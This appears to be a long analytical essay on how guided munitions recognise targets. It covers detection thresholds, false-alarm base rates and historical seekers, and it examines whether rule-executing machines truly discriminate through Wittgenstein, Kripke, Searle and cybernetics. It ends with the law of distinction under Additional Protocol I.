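# Smart weapons: how to verify that one discriminates between targets, and whether it would refuse to destroy itself

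## Smart weapons and the 1981 joke about missiles that turn back

A smart weapon, or guided munition, is a bomb, missile, shell or torpedo that corrects its own path towards a target after release. Some only steer to a spot that a person has chosen. Others use a sensor and a computer to search for a given kind of target, and it is hard to tell whether they really distinguish targets from other things or only apply a crude rule that has worked so far. Because a munition destroys itself when it attacks, one clever enough to distinguish targets might conceivably be clever enough to refuse to attack.

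*A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a dialogue published in *Scientific American* that May, includes a joke about smart weapons that refuse to destroy themselves. Three students are discussing Alan Turing's proposal that a machine could show it thinks by passing for a human in typed conversation. Pat, a biology student, repeats "a funny idea" about what will happen once engineers put intelligence into devices they want to control. Pat says missiles will become less predictable as their tracking computers become more sophisticated, until some "decide they are pacifists", fly home and land without exploding. There might even be smart bullets that "turn around in midflight because they don't want to commit suicide". Sandy, a philosophy student, finds it a nice vision, while Chris, a physics student, is very sceptical, and the conversation moves on.

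The joke combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that intelligence makes a weapon harder to predict. Sandy makes a similar argument a little earlier, that cleverer programs make more mistakes because they take on messier problems, where their models of the world are more likely to be wrong. This argument doesn't require the weapon to have a conscience. A missile with a poor model of the ground can dive on the wrong vehicle, just as a weather program can forecast snow that never falls.

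The pacifist missile refuses for the sake of the people it would kill. It would have to represent them as people, and their deaths would have to count against the attack when it selects an action. The bullet that avoids suicide needs only some representation of its own end and something in its design that weighs against that end. A weapon could have either kind of refusal without the other. For example, it could bomb a crowd from a distance to avoid being destroyed, or spare the crowd despite being indifferent to its own destruction.

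All of these would look the same to an observer at the launch site. So would a jammed fin or a return routine written by the designers. Some larger loitering munitions, which wait in the air over an area, can fly back to base if they find nothing to attack. In the dialogue, Chris makes the general point while discussing minds, saying that someone who judges a machine by its answers sees only its outside. Sandy replies that people have no better access to one another, and compares good questioning to a particle accelerator, which lets physicists work out the inside of something they cannot see.

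### How a seeker finds a target

A munition's seeker finds and tracks a target using a sensor, a processor and software. The sensor, which may be a camera, an infrared detector, a radar or an underwater microphone, turns the scene ahead into a signal. In a step called detection, the software then marks whatever stands out from the background, such as a warm patch on a cold field or a steady tone in a quiet sea.

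The software then classifies an object by comparing its signature, which is its pattern of shape, heat, sound or radio emission, with templates in a stored library. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this method, which engineers have kept using since the 1970s. The software typically identifies tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. If several objects match, it ranks them by criteria people set in advance. It cannot learn a new signature once the weapon is in use.

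Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a signature as either matching a template or not. That result usually depends on a score, because no tank looks exactly like its template, given mud, netting, a turned turret or an unusual angle of approach. The software computes a score *s* for how closely the object resembles the template and declares a target when *s* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The seeker then locks on and keeps measuring the object's direction, while the guidance system moves the fins to steer the weapon onto it.

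Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of targets that the seeker declares to be targets, or the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the object is a target. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of non-targets that it declares to be targets, or the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the object is not a target. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so adjusting it only trades missed targets against false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, engineers need a better sensor or a better way of computing the score.

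How low a false alarm rate has to be depends on what else is lying about. Suppose, to invent a case, that ten tanks stand among a thousand lorries, tractors, sheds and boulders, and that a seeker has *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. If it examined everything, it would declare nine tanks and twenty other things, so more than two thirds of its "targets" would be wrong. With *T* targets and *N* non-targets in the area, the share of declarations that are right is

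*dT* / (*dT* + *fN*),

which here is 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Now raise the threshold until *d* drops to 0.7 and *f* to 0.001. The seeker finds seven tanks and makes one mistake, at the price of missing three tanks where it used to miss one. The choice between those settings is a choice about which error is worse, and somebody has to make it before launch.

The rates also depend on weather and background, so the same seeker has a different false alarm rate over a dry plain than over a wet industrial estate. Boulanin and Verbruggen, drawing on a 2011 technical review, wrote that target recognition is reliable in good weather against an uncluttered background, but that false detections increase significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes more cluttered.

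### From a laser spot to learned recognition

Many guided munitions skip most of these steps because a person has already chosen the target. The Week's *A new generation of smart bombs*, published shortly before the 2003 Iraq war, explained how the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam era worked. Someone in the bomber or a companion aircraft finds the target and points a laser at it. A sensor in the bomb's nose homes in on the reflected light and sends electrical impulses to the tail fins. The bomb needs no template of a bridge or a bunker because it only has to follow the light. Satellite-guided bombs don't need a laser. The crew enters coordinates, and a cheap chip in the tail kit steers the bomb towards them, even through cloud.

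Homing on the target itself is older. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces American practice to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo first used in combat in May 1943. An aircrew decided which German submarine to attack, and the torpedo then steered by the submarine's noise, which it picked up with hydrophones around its middle.

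By 1979, two years before Hofstadter's dialogue, the US Navy had gone further with CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep sea floor. Its sonar ignored surface ships and responded to submarines. Once the Navy had laid and activated the mine, it could detect, classify and attack targets without human help. CNAS rates the danger of a wrong attack as extremely low, mostly for reasons that don't depend on the seeker. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. In terms of the formula, planners had brought *N* close to zero, so a fairly simple acoustic rule was enough.

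Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, works in a similar way in the air. It flies over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in attacking it. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which attacks on air defences had been very important. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, uses it as his example of what makes a weapon autonomous, because it searches for radar or radio emissions and dives on the source by itself. Operators decide beforehand where it may hunt and which kinds of radar take priority. A later version, Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours. Because Harpy responds to radio signals, it can't find a radar that its crew has switched off, and a radar of the right type sends out the same signal beside a clinic as it does on a bare hill.

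The United States built and successfully tested a comparable weapon, LOCAAS, to find mobile missile launchers in areas that could reach 62 square miles or more. It never entered service. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. They had reason to worry about wider searches, because a bigger area holds more things that are not launchers. Britain did field a missile, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, that picks its own targets within an assigned area. It looks for armoured vehicles, and Boulanin and Verbruggen relayed reports that its high-resolution radar can reject buses, cars and buildings. Its operator must still judge before launch whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area.

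Engineers specified the signature in all these weapons. Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, claims that its SPICE-250, a glide bomb with a range of 75 kilometres, can learn a target's characteristics before the strike through deep learning, in which software adjusts itself to fit many examples. *Meet the Spice-250 Bomb*, a July 2019 article in The National Interest, relayed the company's account. The pilot selects a type of target and assigns one to each bomb. The bombs fly to the area by inertial navigation, which needs no satellite signal. The recognition software then takes over, whether or not a person is watching the video link. If a bomb cannot reach its main target, the software can select another.

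A Rafael marketing manager added that it is up to customers to define "target recognition probabilities". That sounds very much like a threshold that the buyer sets, in which case the same bomb could attack on weaker evidence in one air force than in another. All of these claims come from the maker, and those that The National Interest relayed include no detection rate, false alarm rate or independent trial. Only two years earlier, Boulanin and Verbruggen had found machine learning for target recognition confined to experimental research.

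### Three meanings of "smart"

Early in the dialogue, Pat complains about advertisements for "products that think" and does not know how seriously to take them. The word "smart" raises the same problem for weapons, where it covers at least three abilities.

A bomb may be called smart because it is accurate, meaning that it lands where someone aimed it. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of all shots fall. CNAS reports that it was 3,300 feet for American bombs over Germany in the Second World War, and guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. Accuracy does not protect against a bad instruction. The Week quotes an unnamed US officer as saying that such weapons "aren't really smart bombs" and are "just very, very obedient". In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed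 three people, because the coordinates meant for a military supply office were those of the embassy.

Smart can also mean selective, so that the weapon responds to some things and ignores others. CAPTOR, Harpy and Brimstone are smart in this way, however accurate they are. The officer's remark fits them nearly as well, since each carries out a rule that somebody wrote down. It fits SPICE-250 less well, if Rafael describes the weapon correctly, because a learned recogniser carries out a rule that no engineer wrote and that may be impossible for anyone to state. A weapon's obedience is reassuring only to someone who knows the rule it follows. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that people can observe what goes into such a system and what comes out, but struggle to understand the process between, which leaves them unsure how it will react to inputs unlike its training examples.

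This supports part of Pat's "funny idea". Better guidance has made it far easier to predict where a bomb will fall, but learned recognition may make it harder to predict which object the bomb will pick. Neither change suggests that weapons are becoming pacifist.

A weapon could do that only if it were smart in a stronger sense and had some grasp of what a tank is, who sits inside and what happens to them when the warhead goes off. Nothing that Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued in 2017 came near this. Robotic sentry guns could recognise that a shape was human but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and no deployed system could work out why a person was running. Software that interprets images has improved enormously since then. The smart bullet needs a different kind of understanding from the pacifist missile, since it only has to understand its own destruction and not other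 people's deaths.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon in 2026

American policy on these weapons rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reproduced in Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A weapon that can proceed without a supervisor is autonomous even if one is watching and can override it. CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating the weapon, or the weapon selects the target after a person activates it. By this test, Fido is semi-autonomous and Harpy is autonomous. SPICE-250 falls between the two, since the pilot allocates a target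 but the software may substitute another.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that it includes purely mechanical devices, even landmines. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition mainly serves to disown the thing it defines. The two definitions differ over whether a weapon must understand intent or only select targets, so a landmine can be autonomous in the American sense even though it could never object to killing.

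The American wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried among other things about any revision that would compress testing and verification. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon met its early September deadline. A draft by Lundgren and Wood, dated 3 November 2026, gives the 2023 wording as the American definition. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition, though a UN expert group has since settled on one for lethal systems that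 largely follows the American text.

It is harder to establish what target recognition armed forces field in 2026. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes an official who said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The report also describes a targeting doctrine approved in April without public disclosure. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action, but future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

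The official's assurance concerns AI, which is narrower than autonomy. Patriot and Aegis, American air defence systems that date from the 1980s, can select and engage incoming aircraft and missiles in an automatic mode while operators supervise, and CNAS counts both as autonomous weapons. The assurance can be true only if the department does not class their software as AI, or no longer runs them in that mode. Manufacturers are more forthcoming, but they have a commercial interest in their claims. Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of an anti-ship missile that compares infrared images with a library of ship models, puts the chance of the missile attacking a civilian vessel by mistake at close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen could attribute that estimate only to the company.

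## Telling targets apart and following a rule

Suppose an independent trial confirmed Kongsberg's estimate, and its missile passed a thousand civilian ships without attacking one. Someone could still object that the missile doesn't really distinguish warships from ferries, because all it does is compare a picture with a library and apply a threshold. The missile already gives the right output, so the complaint must be that the output comes about in the wrong way. Written out, it is a short argument:

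1. A device that only executes a rule does not discriminate.
2. A munition only executes a rule.
3. So a munition does not discriminate.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Both premises depend heavily on the words "only" and "rule".

### Whether a device that executes a rule can discriminate

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Pat denies that a cash register calculates, because there is "no understanding going on in there". Sandy replies, adapting a passage from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that if cash registers can't calculate because they only spin their gears, then they can't spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people couldn't calculate, because they only manipulate mental symbols, and they couldn't manipulate symbols, because they only fire neurons. Hurricanes and everything else above the level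 of particles wouldn't exist.

Sandy is right about the word "only". A complete account of the gears is compatible with saying that the machine is adding, and a complete account of a seeker's arithmetic is compatible with saying that it is telling ships apart. But whether a device discriminates depends on the rule it executes. A cash register that printed 4.99 whatever the clerk typed would spin its gears too, without adding anything. A machine that sorts coins by diameter separates small coins from large ones, but it also accepts a steel washer of the right size.

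If discriminating means responding differently to targets and non-targets because of the features that make them one or the other, then a device that only executes a rule can discriminate. CAPTOR did so with an acoustic rule. The premise that such a device can't discriminate could still be true if discriminating required something more, such as understanding, but that would need a separate argument.

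The claim that a munition only executes a rule can mean three things. It may mean that an engineer wrote the rule down, which is true of CAPTOR but false of a recogniser trained on examples. It may mean that some rule describes what the munition does, which is true of every munition, but also of a falling brick and a soldier. Or it may mean that the munition grasps a rule and acts on it, as a person does, which no known munition can do.

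### Conforming to a rule and following one

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), an essay from West Point about lethal autonomous weapon systems, uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of rule-following. An agent conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule prescribes. It follows the rule if it also accepts the rule and conforms for that reason, so that its acceptance explains the act and makes it rational. Schieman conforms to infinitely many rules as he types his essay, including one that requires shoes while using a computer. He doesn't follow that rule, because it has nothing to do with why he is wearing shoes.

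A munition can at most conform to a rule. Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that a commander needs nothing more, but he worries about how a trained machine comes to conform. If engineers train it on examples of lawful attacks, without representing the law itself, it will at best learn something close to the rule that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal. What it learns will agree with the rule on all the examples but may differ in a case that nobody included.

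Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil gets it right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. His earlier numbers don't prove him wrong, because they fit "add two up to 1,000, and four after that" just as well as "add two".

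Saul Kripke made the problem sharper in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both rules, and Kripke's sceptic adds that nothing else about her determines which one she was following. Any instructions she once gave herself can be reinterpreted in the same way. Her dispositions don't determine the rule either, because she is disposed to make mistakes as well as to get sums right. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, a community that agrees in its answers can correct someone who departs from them, and without that practice there would be no point in calling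 her answer right or wrong.

The first part of this problem applies directly to seekers. Seeker A might declare a target whenever an object has the outline of a tank, and seeker B whenever a vehicle-sized object is hotter than the ground around it. A test crew drives fifty tanks into position, which heats their engines, and leaves fifty lorries parked overnight with their engines cold. Both seekers declare all the tanks and none of the lorries, so both have a detection rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0. But if somebody drives a lorry across the range the next morning, its engine will heat up and seeker B will declare it a target, while seeker A will not.

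| Object | Seeker A (outline) | Seeker B (heat) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot tank, in the trial | target | target |
| Cold lorry, in the trial | not a target | not a target |
| Hot lorry, new | not a target | target |
| Cold tank, new | target | not a target |

Another fifty hot tanks and cold lorries would not have separated the seekers. Nor does a longer and more varied record remove the difficulty. Suppose that *k* yes-or-no features describe every object, so that there are 2^*k* kinds of object. A rule marks each kind as a target or not, which allows 2^(2^*k*) different rules. If a trial covers *m* of the kinds, the number of rules that fit its results perfectly is

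2^(2^*k* − *m*).

With ten features there are 1,024 kinds. A trial that covered 1,000 of them would leave 24 untested, and nearly 17 million rules would still fit the results. Exactly half of those rules would classify any given untested kind as a target.

Most of these rules are silly, and nobody would build a seeker that applied them, so testers rely on what they know about the design as well as on the record. That doesn't always help, because A and B are both sensible engineering, and testers can't work out which one was built just from knowing that the engineers were sensible.

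They can open the seeker and look, but Kripke argued that a machine's insides don't settle which rule it is supposed to execute. Gears slip and wires melt, and whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. This is less of a problem for a munition than for a person doing sums, because the munition's designers have written a specification. Nobody has to infer from seeker B itself what counts as a target. Its response to the lorry was an error because its buyers asked for a seeker that finds tanks.

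### The dispute over purpose in target-seeking machines

In January 1943, four months before Fido first went into combat, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines have purposes in their own right. On that view, a munition could have a goal of its own even if its designers' intentions determine what counts as a mistake. They proposed to study machines and animals in the same way, by comparing inputs with outputs and ignoring internal structure. Their essay grew out of war work, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow had tried and failed to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

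"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. By this definition, many machines have no purpose of their own. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful".

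Their explanation of the torpedo was negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course according to how far off it is. In a very simple model, a torpedo measures the angle *e* between its heading and the direction of a noise, and turns back by *k* times that angle. The next error is then

*e*′ = (1 − *k*)*e*.

If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots to 15 degrees on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees on the original side, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure in a machine that chases a light. They compared it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

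The equation includes the direction of the noise but doesn't identify its source. The torpedo measures its error from that direction, so it will also steer toward a decoy that makes the right noise. Feedback explains how a munition reaches a goal, while detection and classification determine the goal. Some munitions are guided by signals that don't come from the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine that somebody has set to hit a lamp although it can't detect light. A satellite-guided bomb is similar because it receives nothing from the building at its coordinates.

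Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly all of this. One of his smaller points was that the 1943 essay defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. A more serious problem was that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that sinks the wrong ship has also reached a final condition, and it is hard to explain why that wasn't its goal without mentioning what the crew wanted. In the exchange that followed, Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire, in a broad sense of both words. If a chair collapses under a man, for example, Taylor was willing to say that the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

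In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's objections to their essay, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car chasing a man and ask what difference it makes whether a driver or a set of mechanical sensors is steering. *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback and behaviour, quotes the example. It may make no difference while the chase lasts. But if somebody swapped the man for a warm dummy of the same size, a driver who wanted to kill that man would probably lose interest, while the sensors might keep steering towards the dummy. Like seekers A and B, the two cars behave differently only when the circumstances change in the right way.

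Later philosophers tried to define purpose in machines more precisely. Ernest Nagel's account, which Okasha (2022) reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, has two main conditions. A goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Fido met both conditions. Nagel needed a further condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. He also doubts the assumption, shared by both sides in this debate, that people already know which things have goals and need only a definition to match. People may instead project goals onto nature.

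Nagel rejected the idea that an inner program makes a process goal-directed, partly because people judge goals by watching behaviour and can't see any program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Similarly, the behaviour of a weapon's seeker may be the best evidence of what it responds to, but what it responds to depends on its internal workings.

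### Dennett, Block and Searle

Dennett's "intentional stance" avoids the question of whether the goal is really there. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Sandy's example is chess players who say that a program "wants to keep its king behind a row of pawns". Dennett thought that if such descriptions predict a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether it really has the beliefs and desires.

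The stance works for Harpy up to a point. "It wants to destroy radars and believes there is one on that hill" predicts the dive. But this description fails when the crew switches the radar off, because something that wanted to destroy radars would start looking for the dish, which Harpy can't do. The plainer description "it goes for emissions of certain kinds" predicts more. Using the stance carefully therefore means choosing the description that also gets the odd cases right. That choice is still limited by the behaviour on record. Until the lorry drove past, "it is after tanks" described seeker B as well as it described seeker A.

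Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* challenges anyone who judges by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up each reply. It would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who had filled the store. Sandy, in the same year, dismisses a very similar machine because the number of sentences is "more than astronomical". Block could grant this, because the machine only had to be possible in principle to show that something unintelligent can behave intelligently.

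A seeker could also work from a table that marks every possible image "target" or "not a target". Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 forms, or about 10^77, so no one could build the full table. A seeker that copes with unfamiliar scenes must therefore be computing something more compact. But a table that covers a single trial is easy to build. Ten thousand test images fit on a cheap chip, and a seeker that had merely stored them would score perfectly but be unable to classify a new image. Testers can therefore rely on Sandy's point about numbers only if they use scenes that the builders haven't seen.

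The full table, if it existed, would sort every image as well as its makers could. It would be odd to deny that it could tell tanks from lorries, even though it would be no more intelligent than a telephone directory. This is a reason to treat discrimination between targets as separate from intelligence.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by matching shapes according to a rulebook. The people outside find his answers fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. A seeker's processor is in a similar position. It compares numbers, and "tank" is a label on one of its outputs that means something to the engineers. One objection is that the seeker, unlike the man, has a camera that links it to actual tanks. Searle answered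 the same objection about robots by saying that the camera would just send the man more symbols. Other critics think that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

The argument about weapons doesn't depend on who is right. Searle accepted that the man in his Chinese room gives correct answers, but denied that this amounts to understanding. To use his argument as support for the claim that a device which only executes a rule can't discriminate, one must already assume that discriminating requires understanding.

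### Aircraft, heat and the frog

Frogs snap at flies and at other small dark things that move across their field of view, including pellets that an experimenter throws. Nearly all such things around a pond are insects, so a frog lives well this way. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it detects flies, food, or small dark moving things, because all three descriptions fit its successes. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the strike is probably too fast for the frog to correct by sight, so the outcome depends on what triggered it.

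A simple heat-seeking missile raises the same question. It hits aircraft, which are hotter than the sky behind them, but it also turns towards burning flares that pilots drop. Does it detect aircraft and mistake flares for them, or does it detect heat and make no mistake?

Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of each day. Wright wrote that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can establish by varying artificial light. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha replies that the benefit is probably something else that goes with light, such as avoiding predators, but he agrees that an animal may respond to one thing and benefit from another that usually accompanies it.

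"Aircraft or heat?" therefore combines two questions. The first is what the missile's response depends on, which engineers can test by lighting a flare with no aircraft nearby or by flying a glider, which has no engine. The second is what the response is for. This is hard to answer for plankton, and Wright seems to have got it wrong even though he had correctly learned from the lamps what the animals respond to. It is easy to answer for a missile, because its designers can say that they made it respond to heat so that it would hit aircraft.

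Some later seekers compare heat at two wavelengths, since a flare and an engine differ in how much they give off at each. Such a seeker still responds to a pattern rather than to aircraft as such, but fewer things other than aircraft produce that pattern. It therefore seems to come closer to detecting aircraft, though this is a matter of degree.

### Changing one feature at a time

The experiment with the lamps suggests a working test that needs no theory of mind. A weapon discriminates to the extent that its response changes when the relevant feature changes and stays the same when irrelevant ones do. For seekers A and B, the relevant feature is whether the object is a tank or a lorry, and engine warmth is irrelevant. Only A's response changes if testers swap a tank for a lorry at the same temperature, and only B's changes if they let a tank cool down.

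The original trial couldn't reveal this, because its tanks were all hot and its lorries all cold. The two features changed together, as often happens in the data used to train recognition software. The testers would learn more from a single run with a hot lorry than from fifty repetitions of the old runs. Both seekers had perfect detection and false alarm rates, but those rates apply only to the mix of objects the testers chose.

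Kripke's problem remains. With ten yes-or-no features, a tester who starts from one object and changes each feature once has tried 11 of the 1,024 possible kinds. If the starting object has neither snow on the ground nor netting over the tank, a seeker that fails only when both are present will pass all 11 trials. Testing every pair of changes takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 more trials, or 45 for ten features. Those trials would catch that failure but miss any that needs three conditions at once. A good result therefore supports a claim about the features the testers varied, over the range in which they varied them, but not the unqualified claim that the weapon recognises tanks.

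Some features are hard to change separately. Starting a tank's engine, for example, changes its heat, noise, vibration and exhaust together. If an inflatable tank matched a real one in everything the sensor registers, no software could tell them apart using that sensor alone, so the test may reveal a limit of the sensor. People also have to say which features are relevant, which for a weapon they do in the specification. A munition might sort targets exactly as specified even though law and morality required something else.

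The word "relevant" in that last dependence brings human purposes back in, as someone who sides with Taylor would point out, and a specification is a good place to get them from. Searle's followers would be right to say that a seeker could pass every such test without any idea of what a tank is. The test measures what a response depends on, and Block's table would pass it too.

Schieman argues, more practically, that software trained on examples can handle cases that lie between those it was trained on but struggles with cases outside them, because it has no explicit rule to extend. Recognition software has improved a great deal since he wrote, but seeker A illustrates his concern. A person who knows why armies attack tanks can work out that an old tank that a farmer now uses to pull up tree stumps is not worth attacking. Seeker A attacks it because it has the outline of a tank. Testers can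 add this case to their trials, but only if they think of it before the seeker encounters it in use.

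## Whether sorting targets correctly satisfies law and morality

Seeker A correctly classifies the farmer's tank as a tank, but that doesn't make it a lawful target. Recognising an object, recognising its legal status and judging whether to attack it are separate tasks, and a weapon could do the first perfectly with no means of doing the other two.

### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose a loitering munition like Harpy is circling over enemy territory when it picks up the pulses of an air-defence radar. The crew has parked the lorry carrying the radar thirty metres from a hospital.

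The software recognises the object by matching the pulses to its library. This can go wrong. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons against their legal critics, Wood (2026) notes that missiles that home in on radar emissions may strike civilian radar stations. But suppose the match here is right.

Whether the radar is a lawful target depends on the circumstances as well as on what kind of object it is. The principle of distinction allows the parties to a war to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The fullest statement of it is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but the basic principle binds every state as customary law. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use effectively helps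 the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

A radar that is guiding enemy missiles almost always qualifies, but circumstances can change while the weapon is in the air. If the attacker's own troops captured the radar an hour ago and left it running, it still sends out the same pulses. The crew's status can change too, because the Protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. In an AFP interview carried by Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that a combatant might surrender after someone has activated the weapon but before it fires, and that the weapon may not be able to take that into account.

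If the radar is in enemy hands and its crew means to fight, it is a lawful target, but attacking it may still be unlawful. The Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break these rules. Someone therefore has to ask how many patients are within reach of the blast, whether the radar is protecting anything important at the time, and whether jamming it or waiting for the lorry to drive away would work as well. The radar's pulses can't be used to answer these questions. The enemy may have broken the law by parking there, since the Protocol forbids using a hospital to shield military objectives, but the attacker must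 still take the patients into account.

Gisel gives a similar example, a loitering munition that dives on a radar located on infrastructure that civilians also use, and says this would be at odds with the law. That isn't always so, because a building that carries a military radar can become a military objective through its use. The attacker must then weigh the harm to civilians, and the danger is that such a weapon dives without anyone having weighed that harm.

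A Harpy-type weapon can recognise only the radar. The people who plan its flight must assess legal status and harm hours ahead, for a whole area at once. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Planners can choose an area without civilians or shorten the flight. If the software allows it, they can also enter places that the weapon must avoid. A circle around the hospital's coordinates would protect the patients even though the weapon cannot recognise a hospital, but it wouldn't protect patients in a field hospital that moved into a school yesterday.

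### Whether the duty falls on the weapon or its users

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines can't make the judgements that distinction requires. They think that a machine will miss the subtle cues that separate a civilian from a fighter, or a fighter from someone who is trying to give up. Some add that reading these cues means working out what people intend, which no machine can do. Others argue that certain autonomous weapons are so unpredictable that any use of them would be indiscriminate. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

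1. Attacks must distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets.
2. An autonomous weapon can't reliably distinguish between them.
3. So an attack with an autonomous weapon breaks the law.

Wood replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the law "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". A rifle can't tell a soldier from a child, but nobody infers that every rifle shot is illegal. The person holding the rifle makes that distinction. Likewise, those who send out an autonomous weapon must choose a time and place where its limitations won't lead to an unlawful attack.

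He also thinks that the critics underestimate machines. Most autonomous weapons are for use against equipment, and when two regular armies fight, a weapon often has to do little more than recognise a tank or a jet. People who want to surrender have to show it, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, so a machine doesn't need to read their minds, and engineers can train software to spot those signs. His evidence that they have already done so is thin, because it consists of reports that the makers or users of South Korean sentry guns claim the guns recognise several signs of surrender.

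Fighters without uniforms are harder to identify. Wood points out that human soldiers can't identify them outside combat either, so people and machines alike must hold fire until someone joins the fighting. Software might recognise someone aiming a rifle, but it would have more trouble recognising a lookout or someone telephoning in mortar strikes. Wood suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians.

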